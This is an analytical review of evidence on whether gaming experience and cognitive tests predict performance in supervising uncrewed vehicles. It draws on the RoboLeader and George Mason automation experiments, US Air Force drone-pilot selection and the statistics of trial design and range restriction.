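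Oddly, the ability that benefits changes from one analysis to the next. In 2018, Bediou's group found significant gains in directed attention and spatial ability. By 2023, with mostly the same trials, the estimate for attention had risen from 0.31 to 0.52, while that for spatial ability had fallen from 0.45 to 0.26 and was no longer significant. Zhao's analysis suggests a benefit to memory. Estimates that change this much are a poor basis for a training programme. Most of the evidence is compatible with a small gain in attention, between 0 and 0.3.

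Supervisors would benefit most from better multitasking. In the 2023 analysis, existing players scored 0.86 higher than non-players on tests of multitasking and task switching. The average gain in the trials was 0.41, but this came from only five samples, and the interval ran from −0.29 to 1.11. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether playing action games improves multitasking.

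### A trial with supervision as the outcome

Chiappe's participants took a test about one aircraft, the Israeli cadets were tested on flying, and the trials in the meta-analyses ended with laboratory tests of perception, attention and thinking. To find out whether action games help people supervise several vehicles, researchers would have to test participants on that task after they had played.

Researchers could recruit adults who play less than an hour a week and randomly assign them to three groups, each training for 50 hours over ten weeks. The first would play a shooter. The second would play a slow game, preferably not *Tetris*, because its spatial training could help with maps. The third would supervise simulated vehicles, using different software from that in the final test. Comparing the first two groups would show whether action games improve supervision, and comparing the first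 and third would show whether the games are a sensible use of a trainee's time. Randomizing men and women separately would keep the groups balanced by sex and show whether training closes any gap between men and women.

Before the trial, the researchers could show the games and the supervision task to volunteers outside the trial, as Boot and Simons did with their videos, and pick a slow game that these volunteers expect to help with the task about as much as the shooter. During the trial, they would ask participants how much they expect their game to help, in case the groups' expectations began to differ.

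Each person would practise with an interface that resembles neither game until their scores levelled off, then use it to supervise a dozen vehicles in the final test. The researchers would plan some of the software's mistakes and score whether people caught them. They would name one main measure in advance and publish all the others too, which would prevent the selective reporting that Hilgard's group suspects. Repeating the test after six months would show whether any benefit lasts. Skill at the trained task itself could realistically last that long. Scientific American's *Computer Game-Playing Shown to Improve Multitasking Skills* reports that people aged 60 to 85 who practised a purpose-built driving game for four weeks still had their skill six months later.

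The trial would have to be much larger than those so far. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. For a gain of 0.30, this is about 174. Testing everyone beforehand reduces the number, because the researchers can allow for how good each person was at the start. If scores before and after correlate at 0.5, they need 1 − 0.5² = 75% as many, or about 131 per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, which is plausible over ten weeks, they would have to recruit about 164 per group, or nearly 500 in all. Bediou and colleagues suggested in 2018 that 29 per group would be enough for a gain of a third of a standard deviation, but the formula gives more than 100 even with a prior test.

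The benefit to supervision could easily be smaller than 0.30 standard deviations. Suppose that a game improves attention by 0.30 standard deviations, that attention affects supervision with a correlation of 0.30, and that the game helps in no other way. Supervision would then improve by 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 standard deviations. A trial would need about 1,450 people per group to detect that improvement, even if it also tested them beforehand.

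Employers do not need to detect an effect that small, because it would hardly justify 50 hours of paid time per trainee. With 131 people per group, the margin of error would be about ±0.21 standard deviations. If the games had no effect, the trial would probably rule out a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and employers could use the 50 hours for practice with the vehicles instead.

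## Tests of working memory, spatial ability and attention

Employers who hire gamers for their attention or spatial ability could measure those abilities directly with short tests. Two research programmes have given such tests to people who then supervised simulated vehicles. George Mason University ran air-defence experiments with networked uncrewed aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory ran a series on RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates several robots for the operator.

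### What the tests measure

Working memory capacity is how much a person can hold in mind and use while doing something else. Repeating a string of digits mainly tests storage. Harder tests add a second activity. In one, the person alternates between checking a sum and seeing a letter, and after several rounds has to recall the letters in order. A supervisor does something similar when rerouting one aircraft while remembering that another is low on fuel.

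The RoboLeader researchers used two tests of spatial ability. In the Cube Comparison Test, people have three minutes to judge whether the two cubes in each of 21 pairs are the same cube after a rotation. The Spatial Orientation Test has 32 questions that require people to imagine themselves facing another way. For example, they might have to work out the compass direction of a building to the left of an aircraft flying south.

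Attentional control is the ability to focus attention and shift it at will. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, which had 21 items in the RoboLeader series. Applicants can easily guess which answers look good, so the questionnaire is less useful for hiring than for research.

*An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of experiments in which people worked with automation. It excluded studies in which people steered a drone remotely without automation. Performance correlated with spatial ability at 0.52, working memory at 0.43, attentional control at 0.33 and gaming experience at 0.30.

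These figures give a rough idea of what a question about gaming would add to a spatial test. Among Schuster's ground-vehicle operators, gaming and spatial ability correlated at 0.45. With that figure, the formula for incremental validity gives

R² = (0.52² + 0.30² − 2 × 0.52 × 0.30 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.28

and a combined validity of 0.53, compared with 0.52 for the spatial test alone. The three correlations come from different experiments and different spatial tests, so the exact result means little. But gaming would have to be much less closely related to spatial ability than it was in Schuster's sample to add anything worthwhile.

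The pooled correlations are probably too high. Brady and colleagues describe the underlying experiments as small, with varied findings. Many of the original papers did not report the correlations, so the reviewers had to derive them or ask the researchers. Researchers are more likely to report a trait that predicted something, so the correlations the reviewers could not recover may well have been weaker.

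The review also found no suitable experiments on general intelligence or on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But fluid intelligence was the best cognitive predictor of performance on monitoring tasks (0.40) and multitasking tests (0.42), ahead of working memory (0.31 and 0.27). Some of the apparent benefit of working memory may therefore come from general reasoning. An employer that already tests reasoning, as armed forces do, could gain less from adding a memory test than the 0.43 suggests.

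### Working memory in a simulated air defence

In the George Mason experiments, people supervised several uncrewed aircraft in a simulated air defence, with an automated aid that sent them text messages. Brady and colleagues cite work by de Visser, Ahmed, McKendrick, Saqer and their colleagues as evidence that working memory predicts performance on such tasks. These may not be four independent findings, because Ahmed's group built its 2014 statistical models from experimental data that may well overlap with de Visser's from 2010.

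The models predict a person's performance from the task load, the quality of the messages arriving over the network, and the person's working memory capacity. Load and message quality both affected performance, but how much they did so depended on working memory. Statisticians call this an interaction. A simple model with an interaction, using invented numbers, might be

score = 80 − 20L + 2W + 5LW

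where L is 0 in a quiet session and 1 in a busy one, and W is the person's working memory in standard deviations above the average. A busy session costs the average person 20 points. It costs someone one standard deviation above the average only 15 points, and someone one standard deviation below it 25. The gap between those two people is 4 points in a quiet session and 14 in a busy one. An employer who tried out the memory test only in quiet sessions might discard it as nearly useless.

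Ahmed's group compared three kinds of model. Linear regression, which fits an equation like the one above, works well for conditions close to those in the experiment. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on the most similar cases in the data, and the predictions become less certain as conditions differ more from those cases, which makes it safer for new conditions. A Bayesian network can also estimate inputs from outcomes, such as a person's likely working memory from their performance.

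Predicting how new people will perform is a separate problem. A regression always fits the people in the original sample partly by chance, so it does worse with anyone else. If researchers fit k predictors to n people and explain a share R² of the variance, they can expect to explain roughly this share in new people:

1 − (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) × (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) × (n + 1)/n × (1 − R²)

With three predictors, 40 people and an R² of 0.30, the expected R² in a new sample is 0.16. The validity coefficient drops from 0.55 to 0.40 even if the job stays the same. Each interaction term adds a predictor and makes the drop larger. Researchers can check this directly by leaving out one person at a time, fitting the model to everyone else and predicting the missing person's score. Ahmed's group wrote mainly for designers who need to know how a system will perform with its future users. An employer ranking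 applicants needs accurate predictions for individuals, which is harder to achieve.

In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2014), teams of two did the air-defence task with an aid at three levels of reliability. Performance fell less as the load rose when the aid was reliable. Of the working memory measures, the team's average spatial working memory, which is memory for positions and movements, was the best predictor. Because this measure involves both memory and spatial ability, it is hard to say which of the two the experiment supports testing.

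Teams also did better if they exchanged more messages about enemy locations and more friendly remarks, and worse if they used more words overall. McKendrick and colleagues suggest using both spatial working memory and communication to select operators and teams. Employers could also train people to send short messages about locations. The friendly remarks may be a result of good performance, since a team that is coping has more time for them.

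The George Mason experiments gave conflicting results on whether working memory predicts how well people use automation. Saqer and Parasuraman (2014), in *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, concluded that it predicts both supervisory skill and effective use of the automated aid. Saqer (2015), in *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, found that ability measures correlated with performance on the main task, but only the share of time people spent looking at the aid's message window predicted their use of the automation. Saqer then added a chime and a flicker to draw attention to the messages, but people looked at the window no more than before and used the automation less.

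If the later result is right, working memory helps people do the parts of the task that aren't automated. It would then matter less to employers as automation takes over more of the work. Short-term memory also unexpectedly predicted performance on the main task in Saqer's second experiment, so a simple storage test might predict performance nearly as well as a harder test.

### RoboLeader at three levels of automation

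RoboLeader is a software agent that takes instructions from an operator, plans routes and passes commands to the robots. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether the best amount of help depends on the person. Each of the 30 participants (21 men and 9 women) led a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town: their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when there was a threat or an obstacle, and watch several camera feeds for armed people and vehicles.

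Everyone completed one mission without RoboLeader, one in which it controlled the spacing, and one in which it also proposed new routes for the operator to approve.

| | No help | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness, correct answers | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

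On average, people found more targets with some help but did not improve further when RoboLeader also planned the routes. The effect differed between people with high and low scores on the Spatial Orientation Test. Low scorers found more targets with each increase in automation. High scorers found the most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and at the highest level of automation they found about as many as the low scorers. This interaction between automation and test score was significant (p = 0.030), with a partial eta squared of 0.23, meaning that it accounted for 23% of the variation left after setting other effects aside.

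RoboLeader's effect on situation awareness also depended on the operator's score (p = 0.028, partial eta squared 0.23). Without RoboLeader, high scorers answered 84.0% of the questions correctly and low scorers 57.4%. Each mission had only five questions, so this gap is about 1.3 questions. With RoboLeader, low scorers nearly caught up, while high scorers did not improve.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the most able operators disengaged when the agent did too much. That is plausible, but they report no separate test of whether the high scorers' drop in target detection was larger than chance would produce. The high scorers still did better with full automation than with none.

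The Cube Comparison Test, by contrast, did not predict target detection or awareness, and its interactions with the level of automation were close to zero (p = 0.88 and 0.67). An employer who buys a cube test after reading that "spatial ability" matters could therefore be choosing the wrong test. Imagining oneself in another position is arguably more like following vehicles on a map than rotating a cube is, but nobody predicted that only one of the tests would predict performance.

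The abstract also states that people with high attentional control benefited from more automation and people with low attentional control did not. The evidence comes from eye tracking. As automation increased, the pupils of people with high attentional control got smaller, which can indicate less mental effort, while the others' pupils stayed about the same size. But the difference between these patterns was not significant (p = 0.106). Attentional control also had no detectable effect on self-rated workload (p = 0.78), and Wright and colleagues report no effect on targets or awareness.

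### Gamers in the RoboLeader series

Wright and colleagues classified 13 of the 30 participants as frequent action gamers, who played at least weekly and mostly chose shooter, fighting, racing or real-time strategy games. These gamers had better situation awareness than the other participants (p = 0.042, partial eta squared 0.14). The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.65).

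The gamers also looked more often at the small video feeds from the aircraft and the uncrewed ground vehicle. Wright and colleagues infer that practice teaches people how to use such information. If so, an instructor could simply tell trainees to check those feeds. But looking at the aircraft's feed did not predict awareness across the whole group, so it may not be why gamers were more aware.

Other habits may be easier to teach. In *Strategic predictors of performance in a divided attention task* (Rill, Faragó and Lőrincz, 2018), ten people played a game in which they flipped switches to send trains to the right stations. Acting before a situation became urgent explained almost as much of the difference in scores as three other measures of strategy combined. Ten players are too few for a firm conclusion, but some of what looks like a talent for dividing attention could be a habit that people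 can learn.

### When the automation changes

Suppose an employer tries out the Spatial Orientation Test on operators who manage a convoy by hand and finds that high scorers know far more about what is going on. The employer starts using the test to hire, and a year later installs an agent like RoboLeader. If Wright's results hold, the test is now a poor predictor of awareness, and the employer is turning away people who would do just as well with the new software.

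High test scores could even predict worse performance if high scorers disengaged so much that they fell below everyone else. That did not happen in Wright's experiment, where high scorers only lost their advantage in finding targets. But their performance did drop, and the experiment did not include an agent that changes routes without asking.

The reliability of the automation also matters, as Lin's comparison of good and poor aids showed. According to catlab's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), earlier experiments found that automation improves performance when it is right and harms it when it is wrong, and that the harm grows as the automation takes over more of the task. An ability that seems unnecessary while the automation works well might therefore be one the operator needs when it fails. An employer should check a test again after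 any major software update, and include sessions in which the automation makes mistakes.

### How much of this is chance

The strongest objection to the RoboLeader interactions is that the researchers had many chances to find one. Four measures of people (attentional control, gaming and two kinds of spatial ability) and four main outcomes (targets, false alarms, awareness and workload) give 16 possible interactions with the level of automation. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Wright and colleagues report six of the 16, and two of those are significant. They also report dozens of comparisons of where people looked on the screen.

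The effect sizes also overstate the true effects. With 30 people, an interaction of this kind would have an average partial eta squared of about 0.07 even if there were no true effect, and estimates that reach significance must be much larger. The researchers also split people into high and low scorers at the median, which treats someone just above the median the same as the best scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, this loses about as much information as dropping a third of the participants.

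Researchers ran three RoboLeader experiments before 2013. In the first, described in *Roboleader*, people found fewer targets and had worse awareness with eight robots than with four. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) describes the second, which tested an agent that gave unreliable advice. In the third, the robots had to surround a moving target. Operators managed this 63% of the time by hand and 89% of the time with RoboLeader's help.

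| Experiment | High spatial ability | High attentional control | Frequent gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or eight robots | More targets found | Lower workload | No result reported in the summary |
| Unreliable advice | More targets, better awareness | Better multitasking, lower workload | Better awareness |
| Moving target | No result reported in the summary | No result reported in the summary | More targets surrounded, better awareness |
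| Three levels of automation | Better awareness on one of two tests | No difference in workload | Better awareness |

(Some results for the experiment on unreliable advice come from Wright's account of a later article that appears to describe the same experiment.)

Gaming was linked to situation awareness in three of the four experiments, one of the more consistent findings in favour of gamers, but this link can't show whether gaming causes the awareness. Spatial ability also predicted performance repeatedly, though not on every test. Attentional control helped most with secondary tasks, such as answering messages and watching gauges, when the agent was unreliable.

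The interactions have less support. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which automation brought people with low spatial ability nearly level with the others, but the decline among able people at the highest level of automation has appeared in only one experiment. All of these results come from one group of researchers using similar tasks, and no other laboratory has repeated the series.

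### Experience and ability among officer cadets

Laboratory tests may also predict performance less well once people have learned the job. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* (Hilla, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of 36 of the 40 German cadets recruited. The cadets took the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the cockpit simulation used in Chiappe's trial of action games. They also took a working memory test in which they memorised a row of four fruits and vegetables, then mentally sorted them by colour or size.

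On another day, each cadet lay on a firing range with a modified rifle. A tablet and a sound signal indicated which squares of a grid to shoot at, while the cadet also had to solve sums and memorise radio messages. The score was the change in the cadet's performance between doing the tasks separately and doing them together.

Better scores on the battery and greater accuracy on the memory test were both associated with slightly worse military multitasking (−0.20 and −0.15), but neither correlation was reliable. Length of military service correlated with military multitasking at 0.36. The cadets' weekly hours of gaming predicted none of the measures, although 24 of the 36 counted as gamers and the average was about 11 hours a week.

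In an earlier experiment with 25 people, the same group had found that the battery did predict military multitasking. It failed to do so with new people, perhaps partly because the shooting task was different, but Hilla and colleagues acknowledge that the first result may have been luck. The failure is also a reason for caution about Chiappe's trial, because people who improve on this battery may not get better at a real job.

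Length of service predicted performance in both experiments. The researchers compared 17 background measures, including length of service, with five measures of multitasking and memory. With so many comparisons, a correlation could easily arise by chance, but the earlier result makes that less likely. The size of the relationship is uncertain because, with 36 people, a correlation of 0.36 has a confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.62.

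The scoring biases the comparison against the laboratory tests. Cadets did the shooting task first alone and then with the other tasks, and they shot better the second time because they had practised. The score therefore partly measured how much cadets improved during the session, and those who shot well from the start had little room to improve. Difference scores also tend to be noisy, which weakens their correlations with other measures. If the army had already selected cadets for ability, range restriction would further weaken the correlation with working memory.

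Hilla and colleagues suggest that soldiers gradually learn to treat several duties as a single task, so that differences in working memory matter less. They recommend basing selection more on achievements in training and less on cognitive ability. Their evidence comes from a shooting exercise, which is very different from supervising vehicles, so the advice may not apply. However, it is consistent with Barron's three-year study of military drone pilots, in which aptitudes predicted only the early ratings.

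Employers cannot select beginners on experience, but ability tests may show which of them will learn quickly. This is valuable if training is expensive or many trainees fail. For applicants who have already supervised vehicles, a session on the employer's own simulator would probably be more informative than a memory test.

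## How the US Air Force selects pilots of uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force has good reason to test beginners, because its pilot training is expensive and many trainees fail. In an early study of its course for pilots of uncrewed aircraft, about a quarter of the 139 officers did not finish. Air Force psychologists have compared test scores with training results and supervisors' ratings over several years, so their evidence comes from real careers rather than short simulator sessions.

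Flying an uncrewed aircraft for the Air Force differs from supervising a network of vehicles because a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the cameras, usually fly one aircraft together. A test that predicts success in this job may not predict who can divide their attention among a dozen vehicles.

### From application to training

At first, the Air Force retrained pilots of crewed aircraft to fly uncrewed ones. That became too costly as demand grew, so in 2009 it set up a course for officers who had never flown. *Personnel Selection Influences on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Human-System Integration* (Carretta and King, 2015) reports that the Air Force kept the same aptitude requirements as for pilots of crewed aircraft.

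Applicants take the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, which measures general intelligence and several narrower abilities, including perceptual speed (how quickly a person can find and compare simple symbols). They also take the computerised Test of Basic Aviation Skills, which covers multitasking and coordination and includes tracking targets with a joystick and pedals. The Air Force combines results from this second test, the pilot section of the officer test and the applicant's previous flying hours into a single score, called the Pilot Candidate Selection Method. This score predicts the applicant's chance of completing pilot training.

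In 2013, the Air Force had no minimum composite score for pilots of uncrewed aircraft. The Department of the Air Force's *Applying for Flying Training, Air Battle Manager, and Astronaut Programs* (2024) now sets one. The minimum is only 10 on a scale that runs to 99, according to MilRecruiter's *Eligibility*, a guide for Reserve applicants. A board of squadron commanders then chooses among the qualified applicants, considering their scores and their superiors' recommendations.

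Applicants also need a medical examination and a psychological screening, which includes personality questionnaires and an interview. The questionnaires have no strict pass mark. A psychologist judges whether the applicant has a disqualifying condition, so the screening excludes a few people but does not rank the rest.

The last major scoring change the Air Force has publicised was in 2021. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force refines pilot candidate selection process in support of rated diversity*, applicants can now retake both tests after 90 days and use their best results on the officer test instead of their latest. The composite also counts only the first 60 flying hours.

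In 2025, the Air Force offered up to 60 would-be applicants about 7.5 hours of flying (Air Force Accessions Center, *AETC accepting rated prep program applications through May 30*) and began to overhaul the training of crewed-aircraft pilots (Air Education and Training Command, *Boosting readiness*, 2025). It seems to have kept the same selection tests. Two tanker squadrons still asked for both tests and the composite score when they advertised a September 2026 selection board for crewed-aircraft pilots (State of New Jersey, *Undergraduate Pilot Training (UPT) Selection Board*).

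The cap on flying hours is relevant to the gaming dispute because flying hours, like gaming experience, depend on a person's past opportunities. Flying lessons are expensive, and hours were the second-largest component of the composite. The Air Force found that the chance of completing training rises substantially up to about 60 hours and then levels off. Ignoring the highest bands of flying hours would have qualified 69 more Hispanic, 47 more female and 26 more Black applicants over 12 years. An internal report warned that these extra recruits would have come from the low end of measured ability and might be less likely to succeed, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force tries flight hour cap, flexible test scores* (2021). People who qualify only because a standard is lowered will be close to that standard, so the warning would be more useful with an estimate of how many of them would fail.

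It is also unclear whether the first 60 hours cause the success. People who pay for flying lessons may be unusually keen on flying and might have done well anyway. If the Air Force has more applicants than places for its free lessons, it could find out by assigning the places by lottery.

### Who finishes the course

Carretta (2013), in *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*, followed the 139 trainees, of whom 74.8% passed. The pilot section of the officer test correlated with passing at 0.378. The composite score, which adds the aviation skills test and flying hours, correlated at 0.480 (95% confidence interval about 0.34 to 0.60). The additions raised the share of variance explained from 14% to 23%, but these figures do not show which of the two helped.

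These correlations are high for the field. Among trainees for crewed aircraft, the pilot section's uncorrected correlation with training results has averaged only about 0.17. Carretta's trainees may have varied more in ability, or the high correlations may be due to chance.

Carretta also calculated what would have happened if the Air Force had required a composite score of at least 25. The pass rate would have risen to 80.2%, because the rule would have excluded 12 of the 35 people who failed. Given that pass rate, the rule must also have excluded 11 people who passed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a failed trainee costs and how badly the Air Force needs pilots, who have at times been in very short supply.

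Personality scores have added little to predictions of which trainees finish training. Carretta and King describe a study by Rose and colleagues in which personality scores did not improve this prediction beyond the composite score. Openness to experience did slightly improve the prediction of grades in a later course, where more open trainees tended to do worse.

A study by Chappelle and colleagues looks more favourable to personality tests. The researchers correctly classified 57.1% of trainees as passing or failing using ability and flying experience alone, and 75.2% when they added personality scores. But predicting that every trainee would pass would have been correct for 74.8% of Carretta's sample. Carretta and King also warn that the personality questionnaire has many scales and Chappelle's sample was small, so some scales probably matched the results by chance.

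Passing the course is a crude criterion because a trainee who barely passes counts the same as the best in the class. This limits how strongly any test can correlate with passing. With a pass rate of 75%, even a perfect test with normally distributed scores could not reach a correlation above about 0.73, so 0.48 is better than it looks. Trainees also leave for different reasons, including poor academic work, illness and their own choice, and no single ability is likely to predict them all.

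A larger problem for anyone hiring supervisors is that the course resembles training for crewed aircraft. Trainees start in a crewed light aircraft, and the Air Force later taught them in simulators that display the cockpit of the T-6, a crewed training aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A test designed to select pilots should predict how well people learn to fly from a cockpit. Someone who struggles with that might still be good at operating uncrewed aircraft, but won't get the chance to do so.

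### Ratings on the job

Barron, Carretta and Rose (2016) looked beyond training in their three-year study of supervisors' ratings, which covered pilots of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Torrence and colleagues summarise the results:

| | Uncrewed, first year | Uncrewed, three years | Crewed, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitudes linked to better ratings | Perceptual speed, aviation knowledge | None | Perceptual speed, aviation knowledge, quantitative reasoning, instrument comprehension |
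| Traits linked to better ratings | Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Traits linked to worse ratings | Neuroticism | Neuroticism | Extraversion |

Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to react strongly to stress, and conscientiousness is a tendency to be careful, organised and reliable.

The simplest interpretation of the results for uncrewed aircraft is that ability helps people learn the job, but after a while how steadily they work matters more. This is especially plausible for aviation knowledge, since pilots who start with little of it can catch up. An employer who accepted this interpretation would use aptitude tests to reduce training failures, but would not expect them to identify the best pilots several years later.

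An aptitude could drop out of the results without becoming less important, though. The sample of uncrewed-aircraft pilots was much smaller than that of crewed-aircraft pilots, whose results stayed similar over the three years. Researchers need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. To show that an aptitude's influence fades, they would have to test whether the first-year correlation is larger than the three-year one. Finding that only one of them is statistically significant is not enough.

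The ratings may also favour personality. Carretta and King cite research on US Army trainees by McHenry and colleagues, in which cognitive tests best predicted technical proficiency, and personality best predicted effort and leadership. If supervisors mainly reward effort and leadership, conscientious officers will get good ratings even if others fly better. Supervisors may also have seen little of the flying. Records of missed targets, breaches of procedure and responses to simulated emergencies would show more directly whether aptitude still matters after three years.

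The Air Force had selected these pilots on aptitude but had not ranked them on personality. They probably differed less in aptitude than applicants do, which would weaken the correlation between aptitude and the ratings. Personality scores had more room to vary, so a direct comparison slightly understates how well the aptitude tests predict the ratings.

Selecting on conscientiousness could also make it a worse predictor, because applicants would have a reason to exaggerate it. Williams and King found that air traffic controllers who took a personality test for research exaggerated less than people applying for the job. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, civilian employers in the US also cannot give applicants a test that can diagnose mental disorders until they have made a conditional job offer.

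### Correcting for range restriction

The Air Force's tests probably look weaker than they are because only the people it accepts have results to compare, a problem called range restriction. People whom the Reserve's regular boards select for crewed-aircraft training average 87 on the composite score and 93 on the pilot section of the officer test, according to MilRecruiter's *Selection Boards*.

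The usual correction compares the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among trainees:

corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among trainees, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of trainees' scores. If r is 0.15 and U is 2, the numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.0225 × 3), or about 1.03, so the corrected correlation is about 0.29. By Taylor and Russell's tables, a test with a correlation of 0.29 is well worth using when there are many applicants, whereas one with a correlation of 0.15 barely helps.

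The corrected correlation depends on whom the researcher counts as applicants. Carretta and King report that the IQ scores of Air Force pilot trainees have a standard deviation of 6.63, compared with 15 in the general population. Correcting with the population figure would raise a correlation from 0.15 to 0.32. But Air Force pilots are officers, and officers need a degree, so the applicants do not come from the whole population. If the standard deviation among actual applicants were 10, the corrected correlation would be only 0.22.

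Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers who pool many studies have often corrected too much for the way selection narrows the range of scores. These researchers usually know the amount of narrowing in only some of the studies, mainly predictive ones in which the employer hired people on the test itself. They then assume the same narrowing in all the others, including concurrent studies of existing staff hired in some other way. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving concurrent studies uncorrected unless there is good evidence of how much the scores had narrowed. Their revised estimate for the validity of general cognitive ability tests was 0.31, compared with the long-accepted 0.51.

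In an invented example, an employer hires the top 20% of applicants on an interview, then gives the staff a memory test. Among applicants, memory and interview scores correlate at 0.50, so the staff's memory scores will be only about 10% less spread out than the applicants'. If the test correlates at 0.15 with the staff's performance, the formula gives 0.17. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the employer hired the top 20% on the memory test would get 0.31.

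Critics, including Oh, Le and Roth (2023), replied that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too, so leaving out the correction makes tests look worse than they are. The same example partly supports them. Suppose the interview predicts performance with a validity of 0.30. Hiring on the interview then removes part of what memory and performance have in common, and the memory test's true correlation with performance among applicants is about 0.25. That is below the 0.31 but well above the 0.17 from the formula, which assumes that the employer selected people on the test itself.

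This dispute matters less to the Air Force than to researchers pooling other people's studies. The Air Force selects on its tests and has the scores of the people it rejects, so it can calculate U directly. The formula still does not quite fit, because the selection board also considers recommendations and applicants rank the flying jobs they prefer. If the highest scorers tend to choose crewed aircraft and get them, the trainees for uncrewed aircraft will be missing people from the top of the score range as well as the bottom.

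### Experience in a cockpit

The US armed services have disagreed about whether people should fly crewed aircraft before operating uncrewed ones. The Air Force long insisted that they should, while the Army trains enlisted soldiers who have never flown if they reach a minimum score on a set of vocational tests that includes reading, arithmetic and mechanical comprehension.

In a 1998 survey by Hall and Tirre, pilots of the Predator, then an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, rated about 70% of the tasks taught in several flying courses as necessary for their job. They agreed that enlisted personnel could be trained for it but wanted them to have experience in crewed aircraft. They argued in part that the job involves making quick decisions in combat and giving orders that others will follow. This is a better argument for training people as officers than for teaching them to fly from a cockpit.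 The respondents had also qualified as pilots, so they had some reason to value that experience.

Barnes and colleagues argued in 2000 that people should learn the motor skills for uncrewed aircraft separately, because habits from flying in a cockpit might interfere. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a similar view from the director of operations at an Air Force training squadron, who said the first class of newly commissioned officers had "no bad habits to break".

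The Air Force first tried the change on a small group. Eight of the first ten officers without pilot training passed the initial flight screening, about the same share as among ordinary pilot candidates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With only ten people, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The screening also took place in a light crewed aircraft, so it showed that these officers could learn to fly but not whether they needed that skill to operate uncrewed aircraft. More relevant research found no significant differences in training performance between non-pilots, student pilots and qualified pilots, according to a review by Bennett and colleagues, cited by Torrence and colleagues. According to the review, this research persuaded the military to drop the requirement.

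Accident records fit both positions. Investigators linked Predator accidents to the instruments, poor sensory feedback and pilots who fixed their attention on one thing. They linked accidents involving the Army's smaller Shadow to gaps in training and written procedures, overconfidence and poor teamwork. Cockpit habits might explain some Predator accidents, and a lack of aviation training might explain some Shadow accidents. But the two aircraft also have different controls and missions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of experience.

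A company hiring people to supervise autonomous aircraft has less reason to require cockpit experience than the Air Force had, because its supervisors will rarely steer. They still need to know the rules of the air, how weather affects an aircraft and how to talk to air traffic control. Carretta, Rose and Bruskiewicz found that pilots of crewed and uncrewed aircraft need much the same knowledge of this kind. Applicants can learn it in a classroom and take a written test to show that they know it.

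### A game as a selection test

The Air Force's tests do not cover everything the job requires. Williams, Carretta and colleagues had military experts rate 115 characteristics from job analyses for crews of uncrewed aircraft. The experts considered 78 of them at least moderately important, and existing military tests measured 57 of those. The unmeasured characteristics included understanding spoken information and staying alert for long periods. The reviewers also wanted better tests of how people prioritise several tasks, a skill that supervisors of many vehicles need at least as much as pilots do.

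A game could measure that skill. The Naval Aerospace Medical Institute worked with the company Adaptive Immersion Technologies on a computer game to identify people with the right skills to operate uncrewed vehicles, according to Halldale, a publisher that covers training and simulation. The project is evidence that the Navy took the idea seriously, but no results showing how well the game's scores predict performance appear to be public.

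Testing people with a game differs from asking how much they play because every applicant faces the same situations and the software records what they do. If three vehicles needed help at once, for example, the recording would show which one the applicant dealt with first and whether they forgot the other two. A good score is also much harder to fake than a claim about gaming hours, and people who have never played can earn one.

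Regular gamers may still score higher on a game-based test just because they are used to the controls, in which case the test would indirectly select for gaming experience. Unfamiliar controls and enough practice would reduce this effect. Designers can then check for it by comparing the later job performance of gamers and non-gamers who got the same score. If the gamers do worse, their scores overstated their ability.

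The Navy has had some success with tests that measure performance directly. In the 1990s, Biggerstaff and colleagues tested candidates for external pilot of the Pioneer, an early uncrewed aircraft. Tests of tracking, multitasking and mental rotation predicted how well the candidates did in training, but a test of time estimation did not. These skills were not considered important for the Pioneer's other crew members, such as the internal pilot and the mission commander. A game that identifies good candidates for one crew position could therefore be of little use for another, and a game for selecting supervisors of vehicle networks would have to be validated on people who do that job.

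A new test must also improve on the predictions made with existing tests. Held and Wolfe (1997) found that adding one test of two-handed tracking and two of working memory to the standard vocational tests improved predictions of military recruits' training results. The gain can differ even between closely related jobs. Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) found that tests of attention control did little to improve predictions of performance for student naval aviators, but helped more for student flight officers, who do not fly the aircraft themselves.

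An employer that wants to try such a game should first give it to all applicants and ignore the scores when hiring. Some low scorers will then get the job, and their performance will show whether it would have been right to reject them. This avoids most of the argument about range restriction, but it means hiring a few people whom a good test would have turned away.

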